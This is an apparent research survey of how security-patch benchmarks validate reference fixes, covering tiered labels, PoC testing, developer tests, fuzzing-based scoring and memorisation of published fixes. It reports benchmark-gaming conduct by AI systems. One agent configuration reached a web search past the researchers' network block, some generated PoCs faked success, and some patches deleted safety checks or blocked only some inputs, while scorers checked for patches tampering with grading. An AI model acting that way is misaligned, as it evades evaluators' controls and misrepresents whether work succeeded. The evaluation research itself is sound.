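In this invented example, a C library for reading calendar files crashes when a time zone has a very long name. According to the CVE description, the fault is in the function `read_zone`. A benchmark designer finds five different fixes.

| Source | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The project's advisory | Upgrade to version 4.2.1, with a link to commit A |
| NVD link tagged "Patch" | Commit B, which contains all the changes in version 4.2.1 |
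| OSV | Upgrade to version 4.2.0 |
| Search of the project's history | Commit C, which has the CVE number in its message |
| A user in the bug report | Turn off time zone names |

The designer starts with the advisory, then considers the tagged link, the other database, the search result and the workaround. This is only the order in which to examine the remedies, so the designer also reads the code and runs the PoC. Version 4.2.0 still crashes, which rules out OSV's answer. Commit B stops the crash but changes 40 files. Commit C only adds a test, although Prospector would give it at least 64 points. The workaround stops the crash but makes ordinary calendars display the wrong times.

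Commit A adds a length check to `read_zone` and also tidies `print_date`, a function in another file. The designer chooses the change to `read_zone` as the reference fix, records 4.2.1 as the fixed version, and keeps commit C's test as a candidate for the developer's test.

VulSpot's rules would place `read_zone` in the high tier because the CVE description names it. They would place `print_date` in the medium tier because it is the only changed function in its file, even though it is unrelated to the flaw. In practice, VulSpot would follow the NVD link to commit B. `read_zone` would still be in the high tier, but many more unrelated functions could enter the medium tier.

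A repair benchmark therefore needs tiers that cover the source and the fix as well. The designer might use "high" for a fix commit that the project links to and that stops the PoC, "medium" for a fix linked from a database that someone has read but not run, and "low" for a search result or a version number alone. The fix for the calendar flaw would be in the high tier.

### Reporting scores by tier

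Suppose the finished benchmark has 200 flaws, and the designer tests two repair systems.

| Tier | Flaws | System A repairs | System B repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 70 | 62 |
| Medium | 60 | 36 | 36 |
| Low | 40 | 10 | 26 |
| Total | 200 | 116 (58%) | 124 (62%) |

System B ranks first overall, but its lead comes entirely from the low tier, the flaws with the weakest labels. Without that tier, System A leads by 66% to 61%.

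The table doesn't show what caused the difference. System A's correct patches may be marked wrong because the reference fixes are faulty, or System B may have memorised the same faulty fixes the designer used as answers. The low-tier flaws may also be a kind that System B repairs better. System A's lead of eight in the high tier could also easily be chance.

Checking the 40 weak labels would help to settle the matter. Nguyen and colleagues spent about 105 hours on 3,627 commits, or less than two minutes each. At that pace a person could read all 40 in about 70 minutes, though building the software and running the PoCs would take longer.

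### What strict tiers leave out

A designer could avoid the problem by using only high-tier labels. In VulSpot, dropping the low tier removes 3% of the vulnerable functions, and dropping the medium tier as well removes 19% in C and C++ and 39% across all languages. Even before any tier is dropped, the full dataset includes only 24,257 of the 30,773 CVEs with a tagged commit, partly because the researchers excluded repairs spread over several commits.

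The flaws that pass strict rules may also be simpler. A commit that changes one function is usually a small, self-contained repair, while the flaws that 1Password chose for their difficulty needed changes in several places. Some complicated repairs can still reach the high tier if whoever wrote the CVE description named the functions.

Strict rules can also favour certain projects. VulSpot's "balanced" version limits the number of recent Linux kernel flaws, which lowers the share of high-tier labels in C and C++ from 81% to 67%. This implies that nearly 90% of the kernel functions it leaves out were in the high tier. A benchmark built only from the high tier would therefore be weighted towards Linux kernel repair even more than one built from the full dataset.

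Automatic checking has a similar bias. Nguyen and colleagues gave the open model gpt-oss-20b 100 correct commits and 100 incorrect ones, and it accepted 72 of the correct commits and 11 of the incorrect ones. If 88% of a database's commits were correct, keeping only those the model accepted would raise that share to about 98%. But it would also discard 28% of the correct commits, including some that developers had described vaguely on purpose.

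Well-documented fixes are also the easiest to leak. The CVE number that earns a commit 64 points in MoreFixes makes the fix easier for an agent to look up and for a model to recall. High-tier flaws could therefore have both the most reliable reference fixes and the scores most inflated by leakage. Designers who report results by tier should also separate flaws from before and after the model's training cutoff.

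## x.js and the versions declared fixed that can still be exploited

A label can come from the best available source and still point to a fix that doesn't work. VulSpot ranks written evidence in confidence tiers but doesn't run the repaired code. x.js, a benchmark of flaws in packages for Node.js (software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser), tested repaired versions by running exploits against them. In 94 cases, the proof-of-concept exploit still worked on the version that the advisory listed as fixed.

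*X.js* covers four types of flaw, which let an attacker run code, run system commands, reach restricted files, or alter the built-in objects that other JavaScript objects inherit from. The designers collected 1,738 advisories up to mid-2026 and have PoCs for 1,616 of them. For 1,159 advisories, affecting 965 packages, the PoC has passed every automatic check. New advisories go through the same process, so the benchmark keeps growing.

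### Which source gives the fix

The designers start with GitHub's advisory database and discard advisories that GitHub has withdrawn or not reviewed. They then add information from Snyk, mainly to get more PoCs. Of the advisories in both databases, 10.4% have a PoC only in Snyk's and 8.5% only in GitHub's. Two older benchmarks supplied another 272 flaws, 119 of which were in GitHub's database but with a missing or wrong flaw type.

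When the sources disagree, GitHub's record takes precedence over Snyk's. This keeps the benchmark consistent, but GitHub's record may be the wrong one.

If the advisory names a fixed version, as it does for 65.4% of entries, the designers test that version. Otherwise they search the project's history for commit messages that contain the advisory's identifiers or words such as "fix", "patch", "security" and "sanitize". The search is crude because developers also write "fix" when they repair ordinary bugs. Running the PoC exposes some wrong results, because the exploit still works on an unrelated commit made before the real fix. But an unrelated commit made after the real fix will appear to work, because the code already contains the repair.

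### Testing one fix

One of the paper's examples is a function called `setPath`, which sets a value somewhere inside an object. Most JavaScript objects inherit from a shared template, `Object.prototype`, so a property added to the template appears on all of them. An attacker can reach the template by giving `setPath` the path `__proto__.polluted`. The PoC for this flaw has four parts:

1. Setup loads the package and confirms that a new, empty object has no property called `polluted`.
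2. The exploit calls `setPath` with the malicious path.
3. Validation creates another empty object and checks whether it now has the property.
4. Cleanup removes the property from the template.

The designers first run the PoC on the vulnerable version, where the attack must succeed, and then on the fixed version. They label the fix valid if the PoC still runs but the check in the third part fails, and invalid if the check succeeds, because the attack still works.

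The PoC has to run properly on the fixed version because it could otherwise fail for a reason unrelated to security. If the new release had renamed `setPath`, for instance, the PoC would stop with an error even if the flaw were still there.

### Why the PoC must be valid first

Many of the PoCs come from the advisories, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one when neither database had any. Some PoCs only appear to work. One rejected PoC called the package as a decoy, then ran a system command itself to create the file that was supposed to prove the attack. Another ended with a check that was always true. Both would "succeed" on any version, so x.js would have labelled even a perfect fix invalid.

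A third rejected PoC loaded one of the package's internal files directly. An attacker can use only the package's public functions, and developers may fix a flaw by adding a check to one of those. The internal function behind that check would still be unsafe when called directly, so the PoC would wrongly count against the fix.

To catch such cases, the designers track the attacker's input as the program runs. The input must enter through a public function and reach a dangerous operation, such as one that runs a command. The attack must have a visible effect, and the PoC must not use anything that could produce that effect without the package. The designers also run the final check before the attack to confirm that it fails. They read 100 of the 1,159 PoCs that passed, chosen at random within each type of flaw and period, and found all 100 valid, so the true error rate is probably below 3%.

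These rules also exclude some real flaws. The package shell-quote prepares text for use in a system command, and a flaw in it let attackers insert their own commands. But the package never runs the command, so a PoC would have to run it, which the rules forbid. The designers left out 74 such advisories, and their fixes remain untested.

### The package mirror

Researchers need the same software to repeat a test, but developers can remove old versions from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. For 37 advisories, the vulnerable version had disappeared before the designers could collect it. They now run their own registry, which keeps the vulnerable and fixed versions of each package and every other package the PoCs need. A separate file lists each package's exact version.

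Without the mirror, a PoC that worked in October might fail in December because some other package had changed, and a bad fix would then look like a good one. Old C and C++ software has a similar problem. In a comparison reported in *ARVO*, 63% of the old vulnerable versions would not build, partly because the libraries and build tools they relied on had changed.

The designers also suggest using x.js to evaluate automatic repair. Anyone who does so would have to hide the fixed releases in the mirror and the file in each entry that shows the developers' changes.

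### What happened to 947 fixes

x.js had fixes for 947 advisories. Of these, 812 blocked the PoC, 94 did not, and 41 would not install or were no longer available. The failure rate among the 906 fixes that could be tested was therefore 10.4%. x.js labels both the 94 and the 41 invalid, so anyone looking for fixes that leave a flaw open has to separate the two groups.

Some of the 94 failures may come from bad PoCs. In code injection, 108 fixes blocked the PoC, but only 94 advisories had a PoC that had passed every automatic check, so the designers must have tested at least 14 of these fixes with PoCs that had not. Code injection also has the highest share of invalid fixes, at 21%, compared with 12% for prototype pollution, the type of flaw in the `setPath` example. Code injection fixes may be worse, or the PoCs used to test them may be less reliable.

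A failed check doesn't always mean the PoC is bad. The designers examined 30 PoCs for which their analysis had found no path from the attacker's input to a dangerous operation, and in every case they blamed the analysis or the advisory's label. Using a forbidden ability is a stronger sign of a bad PoC, since 9 of the 10 such PoCs they examined were invalid.

*ARVO* found a similar problem in OSS-Fuzz, where 1,518 of 10,440 records (14.5%) contained wrong information about a crash or a fix. More than 300 flaws that OSS-Fuzz listed as fixed were still unpatched. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because the OSS-Fuzz rate includes records that were wrong about the crash.

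### Wrong version or incomplete fix?

When a PoC works on a version listed as fixed, the advisory may give the wrong version number or the developers' fix may be incomplete. The x.js paper doesn't report how many of the 94 cases have each cause.

When a PoC works on a version declared fixed, that result alone doesn't show whether the fix was incomplete or the advisory lists the wrong version. Suppose an invented function, `setPath`, is vulnerable in version 2.3, the advisory lists 2.4 as fixed, and the PoC works on 2.4 but not on 2.5. The developers may have finished the fix a day after releasing 2.4, so it first appeared in 2.5. The fix would then be sound, and only the version number would be wrong. Or 2.4 may block paths containing `__proto__`, while the PoC reaches the template through `constructor.prototype`, which the developers blocked only in 2.5. The first fix would then be incomplete.

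The PoC gives the same results whether the declared version number is wrong or the fix was incomplete, so someone has to read what changed between 2.3 and 2.4 to find out which is true. A benchmark designer only has to correct a wrong version number, but if the fix was incomplete, the reference fix must include the changes from both releases.

*Beyond the Patch* (2026), a study of flaws in software for building AI agents, gives two examples of unreliable version records. An advisory for LlamaIndex lists version 0.12.41 as fixed, but the function it identifies as vulnerable is identical in 0.12.40. The version number looks wrong, although the developers could have fixed the flaw in the code that calls the function. A CVE record for CrewAI links to a fix commit but gives no fixed version. Other databases treated every release after 1.10.2rc1 as safe, which the study describes as inaccurate.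 The study confirmed the fix in crewai-tools 1.11.1 but did not test every release in between.

x.js also ran the 94 PoCs on the latest release of each package. The attack still worked in two packages, although every advisory for them lists the latest release as safe. One had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000. The flaws are being reported, and x.js withholds the packages' names until GitHub corrects the advisories.

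Even the latest release of those two packages is vulnerable, so the working fix can't simply have arrived one release late. In the other packages, the PoC apparently no longer works on the latest release, so some later change stopped it. Testing the releases in between would show which one first stops the PoC. That would give a better version label but wouldn't show whether the original record was wrong or the first fix was incomplete.

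### Applying a fix and then removing it

A new release often contains many changes besides the fix, and any of them could stop a PoC. In x.js, the median number of lines changed between the vulnerable and fixed versions rose from 70 for advisories published in 2025 to 235 in 2026, partly because a few large packages had many advisories. Comparing two releases therefore gives only limited evidence that the fix itself worked.

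Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, describe a two-sided test that isolates a single change. Their system, BugStone-E2E, learns from old fixes, searches other software for similar flaws and writes patches for them. It tests each patch by running the PoC on the original program, where the attack must work, then with the patch applied, where it must fail, and finally with the patch removed, where it must work again.

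The last step shows whether something other than the patch stopped the attack. If a test server crashed halfway through, the PoC would still fail after the patch was removed. But a patch that breaks the program can also pass this test, as the table shows.

| What happened | PoC with the patch | PoC after removing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch removed the flaw | Fails | Works | Pass |
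| The patch did nothing | Works | Works | Reject |
| The test server crashed | Fails | Fails | Reject |
| The patch broke the program | Fails | Works | Pass |

The paper presents the test as protection against broken builds, but the test needs a separate check that the patched program still builds and works normally. The x.js rule that the PoC must still run on the fixed version provides part of that check.

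BugStone-E2E wrote patches for 23 flaws, and all 23 passed. This is weak evidence, because 12 of the flaws came from two exercises and only 11 from an independent project, OpenAI's Python library. The paper's table of scan results lists no working PoC for that library, and the text doesn't explain the difference. The agent also recorded the results itself, and the researchers did not rerun the tests. They call this part of the system a prototype and say that passing the test does not prove that a repair is complete.

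The 23 patches were BugStone-E2E's own, but benchmark designers can also use the method on published fixes. PatchBench does something close to this when it transplants a flaw. In x.js, the same test would expose an unrelated commit that came after the real fix, because removing that commit would not bring the flaw back.

### Why only 45 of 179 backports remained

Requiring all this evidence can leave very few tasks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, studied tools that adapt an existing fix to another version or copy of a program. In 179 of the 634 C and C++ cases they collected, the developers' fix also changed a test file. They kept only the 45 cases in which the vulnerable program built reliably, the developers' test ran, a PoC triggered the flaw, and the developers' fix applied, built, blocked the PoC and passed the test.

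The other 134 fixes weren't necessarily bad, since some cases may have lacked a working PoC or a program that would still build. The researchers give no breakdown because they assembled the evidence over several rounds. They call the results for the 45 cases exploratory and not representative of the full set.

The 45 remaining cases may also be easier. The best tool, PortGPT, produced a patch equivalent to the developers' own in 80.0% of them, compared with 65.8% of all 634. However, a larger share of the 45 fixes need real changes to suit the new code (42%, compared with 28%). With only 45 cases, some of the difference in PortGPT's results could be chance.

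Running the patches also changed two verdicts. One PortGPT patch matched the developers' code but failed when run, perhaps because of something in the files that the comparison left out. Another didn't match but blocked the PoC and passed the developers' test. These two disagreements cancelled out, so PortGPT's total was 36 out of 45 by either measure.

### Incomplete fixes that CyberGym's agents found by accident

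Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *CyberGym* that some fixes were incomplete even though they had already passed a PoC test. Their benchmark contains 1,507 flaws, mostly from ARVO, for which agents write PoCs rather than repairs. Before using a flaw, they confirmed that its original PoC crashed the vulnerable version and not the fixed one. An agent's PoC has to do the same.

In 759 instances, however, an agent's PoC also crashed the fixed version. Such a crash can come from a different flaw, so the researchers looked for crash reports that closely resembled the one from the original PoC, then checked by hand whether both crashes had the same cause. They found 18 incomplete fixes in 15 projects, one of which still affected the latest version.

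One incomplete fix was in GDAL, a library for reading maps and other geographic data. A damaged JPEG image could make the program call an error-handling function that GDAL had never supplied. The developers repaired this over three commits, but the benchmark treated the first as the complete fix. An agent found an input that still crashed the program at the same place.

For all 18 flaws, Wang and colleagues replaced the version declared fixed with the first one that fully repaired the flaw. Otherwise, an agent that found a remaining gap would have failed the task because its PoC crashed the supposedly fixed program. *PoCo* (2025), which tests agents on flaws in blockchain programs, describes the same risk in using developers' fixes to judge PoCs, but reports finding no incomplete fixes in its own set.

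The 18 cases are only about 1% of CyberGym's flaws, but there are probably more. The agents were trying to reproduce known flaws rather than defeat the fixes, and even the best succeeded on only about a fifth of the tasks. The comparison of crash reports could also miss a flaw that crashed the program in a different place the second time.

### Blocking one PoC does not close every variant

A fix has to block every way of exploiting a flaw. Each of the 812 fixes that x.js labels valid blocked the PoC that the designers ran, but might not block others. In the invented `setPath` example, a PoC that used `__proto__` would have failed on version 2.4, so x.js would have labelled that incomplete fix valid.

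Incomplete fixes often start with a wrong diagnosis. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examines 26 cases in the Linux kernel, including some where developers misjudged the cause because the crash was misleading. In one, they tried to prevent the use of a null pointer, but the correct repair was a lock to keep operations from interfering with each other. Flaws like this may appear only when the timing is right, so one failed run of a PoC is weak evidence that a fix works.

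A fix can also create a new flaw, which the old PoC would probably miss. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of flaws that needed several patches, describes a Linux fix with faulty validation that a later patch had to correct. It advises users to apply all the patches in order. A benchmark that records one fix commit per flaw would omit the later patches.

Finding the remaining gaps requires PoCs that also work on the fixed version, like the 66 exploits that Iranmanesh and colleagues scored separately for P2Patch. CyberGym's rule would exclude such a PoC because the published fix doesn't block it.

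The x.js data also show how often similar flaws appear after a fix that blocked the original PoC. Of the 278 advisories from 2026 that the designers analysed, 125 (45%) concerned a type of flaw that developers had already fixed in the same package. One AI agent, OpenClaw, accounted for 50 of the 125, but the share was still 34% without it. These figures don't show that the earlier fixes were incomplete, since the new flaw may be in unrelated code. Closer scrutiny of popular packages could also explain part of the rise.

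The designers plan to test each fixed version against variations of its PoC. Some repair benchmarks already score patches with several inputs for the same flaw.

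## SIExBench, PVBench and tests taken from the published fix

A patch that blocks one PoC may still leave the flaw open, so some benchmarks also run the developers' test, which catches many shallow repairs. But the developers wrote that test for their own fix, and it may check for details, such as the wording of an error message, that another correct repair would not share. The stricter test can therefore again favor a model that remembers the published fix, because a model that works out its own repair has to guess those details.

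### PVBench adds the developers' tests

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, measured how many patches these tests reject. Their benchmark, PVBench, has 209 flaws from 20 C and C++ projects, including PHP and the standard Python interpreter. They left out flaws whose fix also added a feature, because the developer's test might check for that feature.

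Three repair systems (PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent) were each run with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, and each combination made five attempts at each flaw. Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that stopped the PoC and passed the project's older tests. But 1,250 of those patches (42.3%) failed the developer's test. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate from 47.1% to 27.1%. The share that failed ranged from 32.3% for SWE-agent to 49.8% for San2Patch, both with Claude Sonnet 4. For 28% of the flaws, some patches stopped the PoC and passed the older tests, but none passed the developer's test.

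The researchers then compared the developers' fixes with the 1,702 patches that passed every test. They judged 74.4% of the patches equivalent, and most of the rest worked but were slower or harder to understand. The other 10.1% were wrong. Some of these deleted the safety check that had stopped the program, and others set aside far more memory than the program needed. Some shallow repairs therefore pass developers' tests too.

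### The test for PHP's range() function

The cause of the crash in PHP's `range()` function explains why the developers' fix passes their test and the cruder patch fails it. The function lists the values between two arguments. PHP gives each type of value a type code: 5 for a decimal number, 6 for text and 7 for an array. If either argument has a type code of 6 or more, `range()` enters its text branch. That branch should send any pair made up of text and a number to the numeric branch, and it identifies these pairs by adding the two type codes. Two pieces of text add up to 12, so it treats any lower sum as a mixed pair. But a decimal number and an array also add up to 12, so the function treats both as text and crashes.

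Le and colleagues give `range(9.9, [])` as the crashing call, where `[]` is an empty array. The title of the developers' test has `range(9.9, '0')` instead. With the ordinary code for text, the codes in that call would add up to 11 and it wouldn't crash, so PHP seems to give a single digit in quotes the code 7 as well.

The developers replaced the sum with a direct check of whether either code is below 6. The call `range(9.9, '0')` then takes the branch for numbers and returns ten values, from 9.9 down to 0.9. The repair system's cruder patch keeps the sum and, just before the point of the crash, adds a check that stops the function with an error unless both arguments are text.

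The developer's test requires the exact list of ten values. This is fair because PHP's documentation says `range()` accepts a mixture of numbers and text, so a programmer who had never seen the fix could work out the right result.

### Results for three Claude models

Le and colleagues ran the developer's test on all 112 of their tasks. The table shows the results for three Claude models, all using the open-source agent OpenCode.

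| Model | PoC stopped | Older tests passed | Developer's test passed | Stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

The older tests rejected very few patches. Showing the agent the PoC improved its results against the PoC much more than its results on the developer's test. On the 62 Go tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 stopped the PoC 69.4% of the time without seeing it and 95.2% after seeing it, while its pass rate on the developer's test rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

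From Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.7, the pass rate rose by 16.9 percentage points on the developer's test and 12.5 on the PoC, where there was less room to improve. Le and colleagues nevertheless write that newer models improved much more slowly on the developer's test than on the PoC. Opus 4.7 may write better repairs. It may also remember more of the published fixes, which would help most on tests written for those fixes. When the researchers let an agent find a fix through a web search or the version history, its patches passed the developer's test.

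### When a test fits only one repair

Developers often write these tests by applying their fix, running the PoC and recording what the program does. Yu and colleagues found that several projects, including PHP and the XML library libxml2, have scripts that do this automatically. To pass, a patch must then reproduce the recorded result, including any details unrelated to security.

One libxml2 test uses a file in which an element refers to itself, and requires an exact error message. A patch that rejected the file with a different message would fail, even if it was just as safe. Other tests require details that are easier to guess. For example, a Python test passes the wrong type of argument to a function and requires a `TypeError`, the error most Python programmers would choose.

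Two safe repairs can behave differently. In the invented image library with room for 64 colours, the developers' fix rejects any file whose stated colour count is above 64. Another repair could read the first 64 colours and ignore the rest. If the developers' test requires the program to reject the file, the second repair fails the test even though it is safe.

PVBench doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers sorted all 1,250 failing patches into three groups: patches that broke the software's specification (54.4%), missed the root cause (41.2%) or had poor coding practice (4.4%). They had no group for correct patches that the test wrongly rejected. They also counted a patch as missing the root cause if it changed a different function from the developers' fix. Programmers can sometimes repair a flaw properly in more than one place, though many of these patches probably were shallow.

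Le and colleagues acknowledge that some developer-written tests may be too narrow and suggest treating the pass rate as a lower bound on patch quality. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* similarly found tests that were "often overly specific" in ordinary software tasks.

### How PatchBench scores a patch

*PatchBench*, from Maryland researchers, relies less on what developers chose to test. It generates new inputs for each task by fuzzing the vulnerable program in two ten-minute stages. The first starts from the PoC and follows its path through the program before branching off, and the second searches more widely. It then runs the inputs on both the vulnerable program and a copy with the researchers' reference fix. Inputs that cause the crash only in the vulnerable program count as new PoCs for the flaw, and inputs that crash neither count as ordinary inputs. The first stage found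 a median of 33 new PoCs per flaw, and the second found 4.

A patch solves the task if it passes four checks:

1. None of the PoCs triggers a sanitizer report.
2. None of the ordinary inputs triggers one either.
3. On ordinary inputs, the program's output matches that of the copy with the reference fix.
4. The program passes every unit test that the copy with the reference fix passes.

The third check compares the program's final output, not its internal state as in AutoPatchBench, because two correct programs can reach the same result in different ways. The researchers also run the reference copy three times and discard any input whose output varies.

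The table shows the share of the 213 tasks on which each agent's patch passed the PoC check, the three checks on ordinary behaviour, and all four checks, with each share given separately.

| Agent | Model | All PoCs stopped | Ordinary behaviour kept | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
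| Atlantis | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

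On average, the agents stopped the original PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%. Scoring by the PoC alone would therefore have inflated the average solve rate 1.83-fold. It would also have ranked OpenHands with GPT-5 fourth instead of eighth. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original PoC but failed another check, 41 added code near the crash that blocked only some harmful inputs. Raising Codex's limit from $5 to $25 per task increased its solve rate only slightly, to 61.5%.

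For inputs that crash the vulnerable program, this scoring is more tolerant than most developers' tests. The patched program may reject the input or process it, as long as it triggers no sanitizer report, so both repairs to the image library would pass the first check. On ordinary inputs, though, its output must match the reference fix's output. The unit tests may also reintroduce some narrow requirements, because PatchBench uses newer versions of each project, and those versions may include the test added with the original fix.

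The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, to see whether that check rejects correct patches. None had properly repaired the flaw. This is good evidence for the comparison, but with only 18 patches, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as 15%. Dropping the comparison would have raised the average solve rate by 8.1 percentage points. The researchers report no similar review of patches that failed the unit tests. They found that about 7% of the accepted patches from Codex and Atlantis left part of the root cause in place.

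### SIExBench rewrites 57 tests

*SIExBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the developers' tests but removes requirements that don't affect security. Its 161 flaws, taken from 64 Python and Java projects, all expose sensitive information such as passwords or private records.

In one task, a program logged its database address, including the username and password. The developers' fix replaced the username and password with three asterisks each, and their test checked for that exact text, so a patch that used four asterisks would have failed. The rewritten test checks only that the username and password no longer appear.

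The researchers found requirements like this in 57 of the 161 tasks (35%). Two researchers checked each rewritten test against the bug report, the developers' fix and the original test, and revised it until they agreed. The final tests still had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass with the developers' fix.

On average, the 18 tested combinations of repair system and model passed the rewritten tests in 36.0% of tasks and the original tests in 29.1%. Roughly one in five patches that removed the exposure would therefore have failed because of a detail in the original test.

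Rewriting the tests also changed the systems' ranking. The agent mini-swe-agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 came second on the original tests, passing 58 tasks, but tied for seventh on the rewritten ones with 65. Codex with Qwen3.5-Plus overtook it, rising from 53 to 69. The margins are small, so the exact order means little, but the narrow tests clearly lowered some systems' scores more than others'.

A looser test may accept an incomplete repair, such as one that hides a password in one log but not another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss some ways information can leak, and they don't estimate how often. The rewritten tests are still strict, since 62.1% of failed attempts produced a valid patch that left the information exposed.

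### How CWE-bench checks its scoring

SIExBench accepts more kinds of repair, but a memorised fix still passes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues designed CWE-bench to accept other correct repairs and reject memorised ones. They inject new flaws into each project, so they write their own exploits and tests of normal behaviour. A patch passes if it blocks the exploits and the software still works.

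To find faults in the scoring programs, the designers had panels of AI agents judge patches. Each judge worked in its own copy of the project, where it could read the code, build the software and run the scoring program. It decided whether the patch closed the flaw, kept legitimate functions working and blocked variations of the attack. It also checked that the software built properly and that the patch had not tampered with the scoring.

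When the judges and the scoring program disagreed, a person reviewed the patch. If the program had rejected a sound repair because one of its checks depended on the structure of the reference fix, the designers replaced that check with one that tested behaviour. If it had accepted an incomplete repair, they added a test to catch it. They used the judges only to design the scoring, not to produce the final results.

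The designers also require that an agent be able to infer every graded behaviour from its instructions. A test that checks for exactly three asterisks would break this rule unless the instructions mentioned them.

Rejecting a memorised fix doesn't require them to detect memory, because the published fix for a project's old flaw shouldn't repair the new ones.

They don't report how many checks they changed or how often the final scoring still rejects a correct repair. They have released 100 tasks with their scoring programs and 4,400 attempts by agents, so other researchers could measure this.

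The table compares how the four benchmarks treat a different correct repair and a copy of the published fix.

| Benchmark | Basis for the score | Different correct repair | Copy of the published fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVBench | PoC, older tests and the developer's test | May fail | Passes |
| PatchBench | Many PoCs, unit tests and comparison with the reference fix | Passes if ordinary behaviour matches | Must be adapted to the altered code |
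| SIExBench | Developers' tests, rewritten where too narrow | Should pass | Passes |
| CWE-bench | The designers' own exploits and tests of behaviour | Should pass | Fails |

### Does remembering the fix help on developers' tests?

Tests taken from the published fix probably favor models that remember the fix, but no published study seems to have measured by how much. The clearest example comes from ordinary software, where a Django task's tests required a parameter name that GPT-5.2 remembered.

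This could change how systems rank. Suppose a benchmark has 100 flaws, and its tests reject one in five correct repairs that differ from the published fix. One system writes 80 correct repairs, all different from the published fixes, and 64 pass. Another reproduces 50 published fixes and writes 25 other correct repairs, of which 20 pass. The second system ranks first with a score of 70, but tests that accepted every correct repair would put the first system ahead, 80 to 75.

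SIExBench gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Narrow requirements lowered the average system's pass rate on the original tests by 6.9 percentage points, so remembering those details could have raised it by at most that much for patches that had already removed the exposure. Memory could also help a system find a repair, but that would raise its score on both versions of the tests.

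Le and colleagues' argument that a model reproducing published fixes should pass more developers' tests assumes that recall helps, without measuring the benefit.

Zhang and colleagues came closer when they split their set of flaws at 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among their three main models. The average success rate was 29.5% on the 105 older flaws and 31.6% on the 56 newer ones, so the models did no better overall on the older flaws. But these figures come from the rewritten tests, which remove the details that a remembered fix would help with most.

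The same study accidentally produced some evidence about the effect of looking up fixes. Codex with Qwen3.5-Plus could at first use a web search run by the model's provider, which the researchers' network block did not cover. It repaired 64 flaws with the search available and 58 after the researchers disabled it. This comparison also used only the rewritten tests, and some of the difference could be chance.

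The researchers could test this more directly with their existing data by counting, separately for older and newer flaws, the patches that pass the rewritten test but fail the original. If the original tests rejected 10% of successful patches for older flaws and 20% for newer ones, memory of the published fixes would be a likely reason, provided that the tests in both groups were equally narrow. But if the rewritten tests are spread evenly across the flaws, only about 20 cover newer ones, so the comparison could detect only a large effect.
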